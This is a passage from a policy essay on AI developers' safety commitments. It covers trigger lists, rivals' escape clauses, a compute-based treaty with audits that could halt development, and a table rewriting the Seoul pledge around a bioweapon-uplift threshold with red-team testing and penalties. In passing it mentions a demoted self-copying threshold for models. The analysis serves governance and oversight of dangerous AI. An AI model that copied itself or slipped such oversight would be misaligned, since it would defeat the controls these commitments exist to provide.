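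This would stop people from getting used to each new danger as it arrives. Someone who finds a sign less alarming now than they would have in 2020 should be able to say what they have learned since. But the author chose the triggers after machines had met them. Many of the thousands of lists people could have written in 2020 would have included signs that still haven't appeared or that turned out to be poor proxies. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" is so broad that a harmless program for booking meetings might qualify. The pause might also never end, since safety researchers rarely all agree.

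A better version would use promises people actually made. Many old policies and lists of warning signs are still available, including Etzioni's canaries and the first versions of the companies' frameworks. Before releasing a model, a company could publish what each earlier version of its policy would have required and explain any difference. It could still follow the new policy, but readers wouldn't have to compare old documents to see what had changed.

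### Rivals and the conditional treaty

Competition can lead a company to break a promise it fully intended to keep. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the leading developers as stuck in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each get a payoff of 3 if both pause and 1 if both carry on. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both paused. A fine of more than 1 on any company that carries on would make pausing the better choice for each. The companies can't fine each other, so they need a government or an enforceable agreement.

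Karnofsky suggested letting a company suspend its commitment if a developer that doesn't follow similar rules is close to building more capable models. OpenAI has a comparable clause for rivals that have already released dangerous systems. Such a clause makes a commitment easier to sign, but if every company has one, one careless developer could free them all from their commitments. The clause does less damage if someone outside the company decides when it applies, and if it covers only the safeguards that put the company at a real disadvantage.

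In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They were not yet asking for a slowdown, according to the text reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

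Scholefield and her colleagues had already proposed a treaty that would provide some of these means. It would place any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power under strict oversight. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, and could halt development if the risk was unacceptable. It makes sense to select models for audit by computing power, which outsiders can measure fairly easily, but to base decisions to halt on the audits, because computing power is only a rough guide to danger.

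Choosing the amount would be difficult. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from $10^{21}$ to $10^{25}$ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. The right figure also falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a developer could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power after two years. The treaty would need frequent revisions, and each one would give governments a chance to weaken it.

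Another objection is that a conditional treaty lets everyone race until they are close to danger and assumes they can stop in time. This is a good argument for setting the trigger well before the danger point, but it applies to every if-then commitment and would rule out anything short of stopping now. The EU's experience suggests a harder problem, which is that a government would have to let its own safety institute halt one of its leading companies while rivals abroad claimed to be complying. Inspectors would also need access to data centres that hold commercial and military secrets, and any body powerful enough to stop AI development everywhere could abuse that power.

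Amodei thinks countries could most easily agree to ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He thinks it would be harder to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree to limit how fast AI can improve itself. Any of these agreements would need ways to check compliance, which take years to build. IFP, an American think tank, therefore recommends that the United States use its talks with China to start preparing verification measures, which would be useful even without a treaty.

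### One pledge, rewritten

In Seoul in 2024, companies promised that "in the extreme" they would not develop or deploy a model "if mitigations cannot be applied to keep risks below the thresholds". Each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether its safeguards were good enough. The pledge has no rule for unclear test results and no penalty for breaking it. The table shows the pledge rewritten for Karnofsky's weapons example. The numbers are illustrative, and a company would need specialists to set the real ones.

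| Clause | What it would cost |
|---|---|
| *Trigger.* This pledge applies to any model that would give a college graduate with $50,000, six months and no relevant training more than a 10% chance of making and releasing a weapon able to kill 1,000 people. | It misses models that mainly help trained scientists, and every other kind of danger. |
| *Margin.* We will test every model before using it inside the company, and every three months during training. We will start building the safeguards when our forecasts put the trigger 13 months away. | Testing slows research, and some safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary. |
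| *Unclear results.* If a model matches specialists on quick written tests, we will treat it as having met the trigger until a laboratory trial gives good evidence that it hasn't. | There will be false alarms. A harmless model could stay off the market for months, and biologists would lose a useful tool. |
| *Judge.* We will appoint one member of a panel, the state will appoint another, and those two will choose a third. The panel may open an inquiry at any time and will publish its decisions. | The panel could make mistakes or leak secrets, and few qualified people have no ties to the industry. |
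| *Response.* We will not release the model until two outside teams have each spent eight weeks failing to get weapons advice from it. If the panel finds that a terrorist group or one dishonest employee could steal the weights, we will stop training more capable models until we fix this. | The company loses sales and research time, and may fall behind. |
| *Changes.* We may strengthen this pledge at once. If we weaken it, we will publish our reasons and wait 12 months, unless the panel agrees that new evidence about the danger justifies acting sooner. | The company could be stuck with a bad rule for a year. |
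| *Rivals.* The panel may lift the pause on training for 90 days at a time if a competitor has a comparable model without comparable protection. The limits on release will stay. | The company loses ground while the panel investigates, and a careless rival can still restart the race. |
| *Penalty.* If we break this pledge, we will forfeit everything the model has earned since the breach and $1 billion that we have placed with a trustee. | The money can't be used for anything else, and staff have a reason to hide problems. |

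The changes clause would have blocked Anthropic's last-minute change to its security standard, because the company cited no new evidence. Anthropic had better grounds for demoting the self-copying threshold, but the clause could have delayed that change by a year, since a panel of cautious people might well have rejected the company's reasoning.

If a company would lose a billion dollars for ignoring a dangerous test result, the commitment must also treat skipping the test as a breach. Otherwise, the company could avoid the penalty by not testing.

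A company could have kept every clause of a pledge on weapons advice and still had the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with weapons advice. It would need a separate pledge for hacking, with its own trigger and tests, and another for each other danger it could describe in advance.
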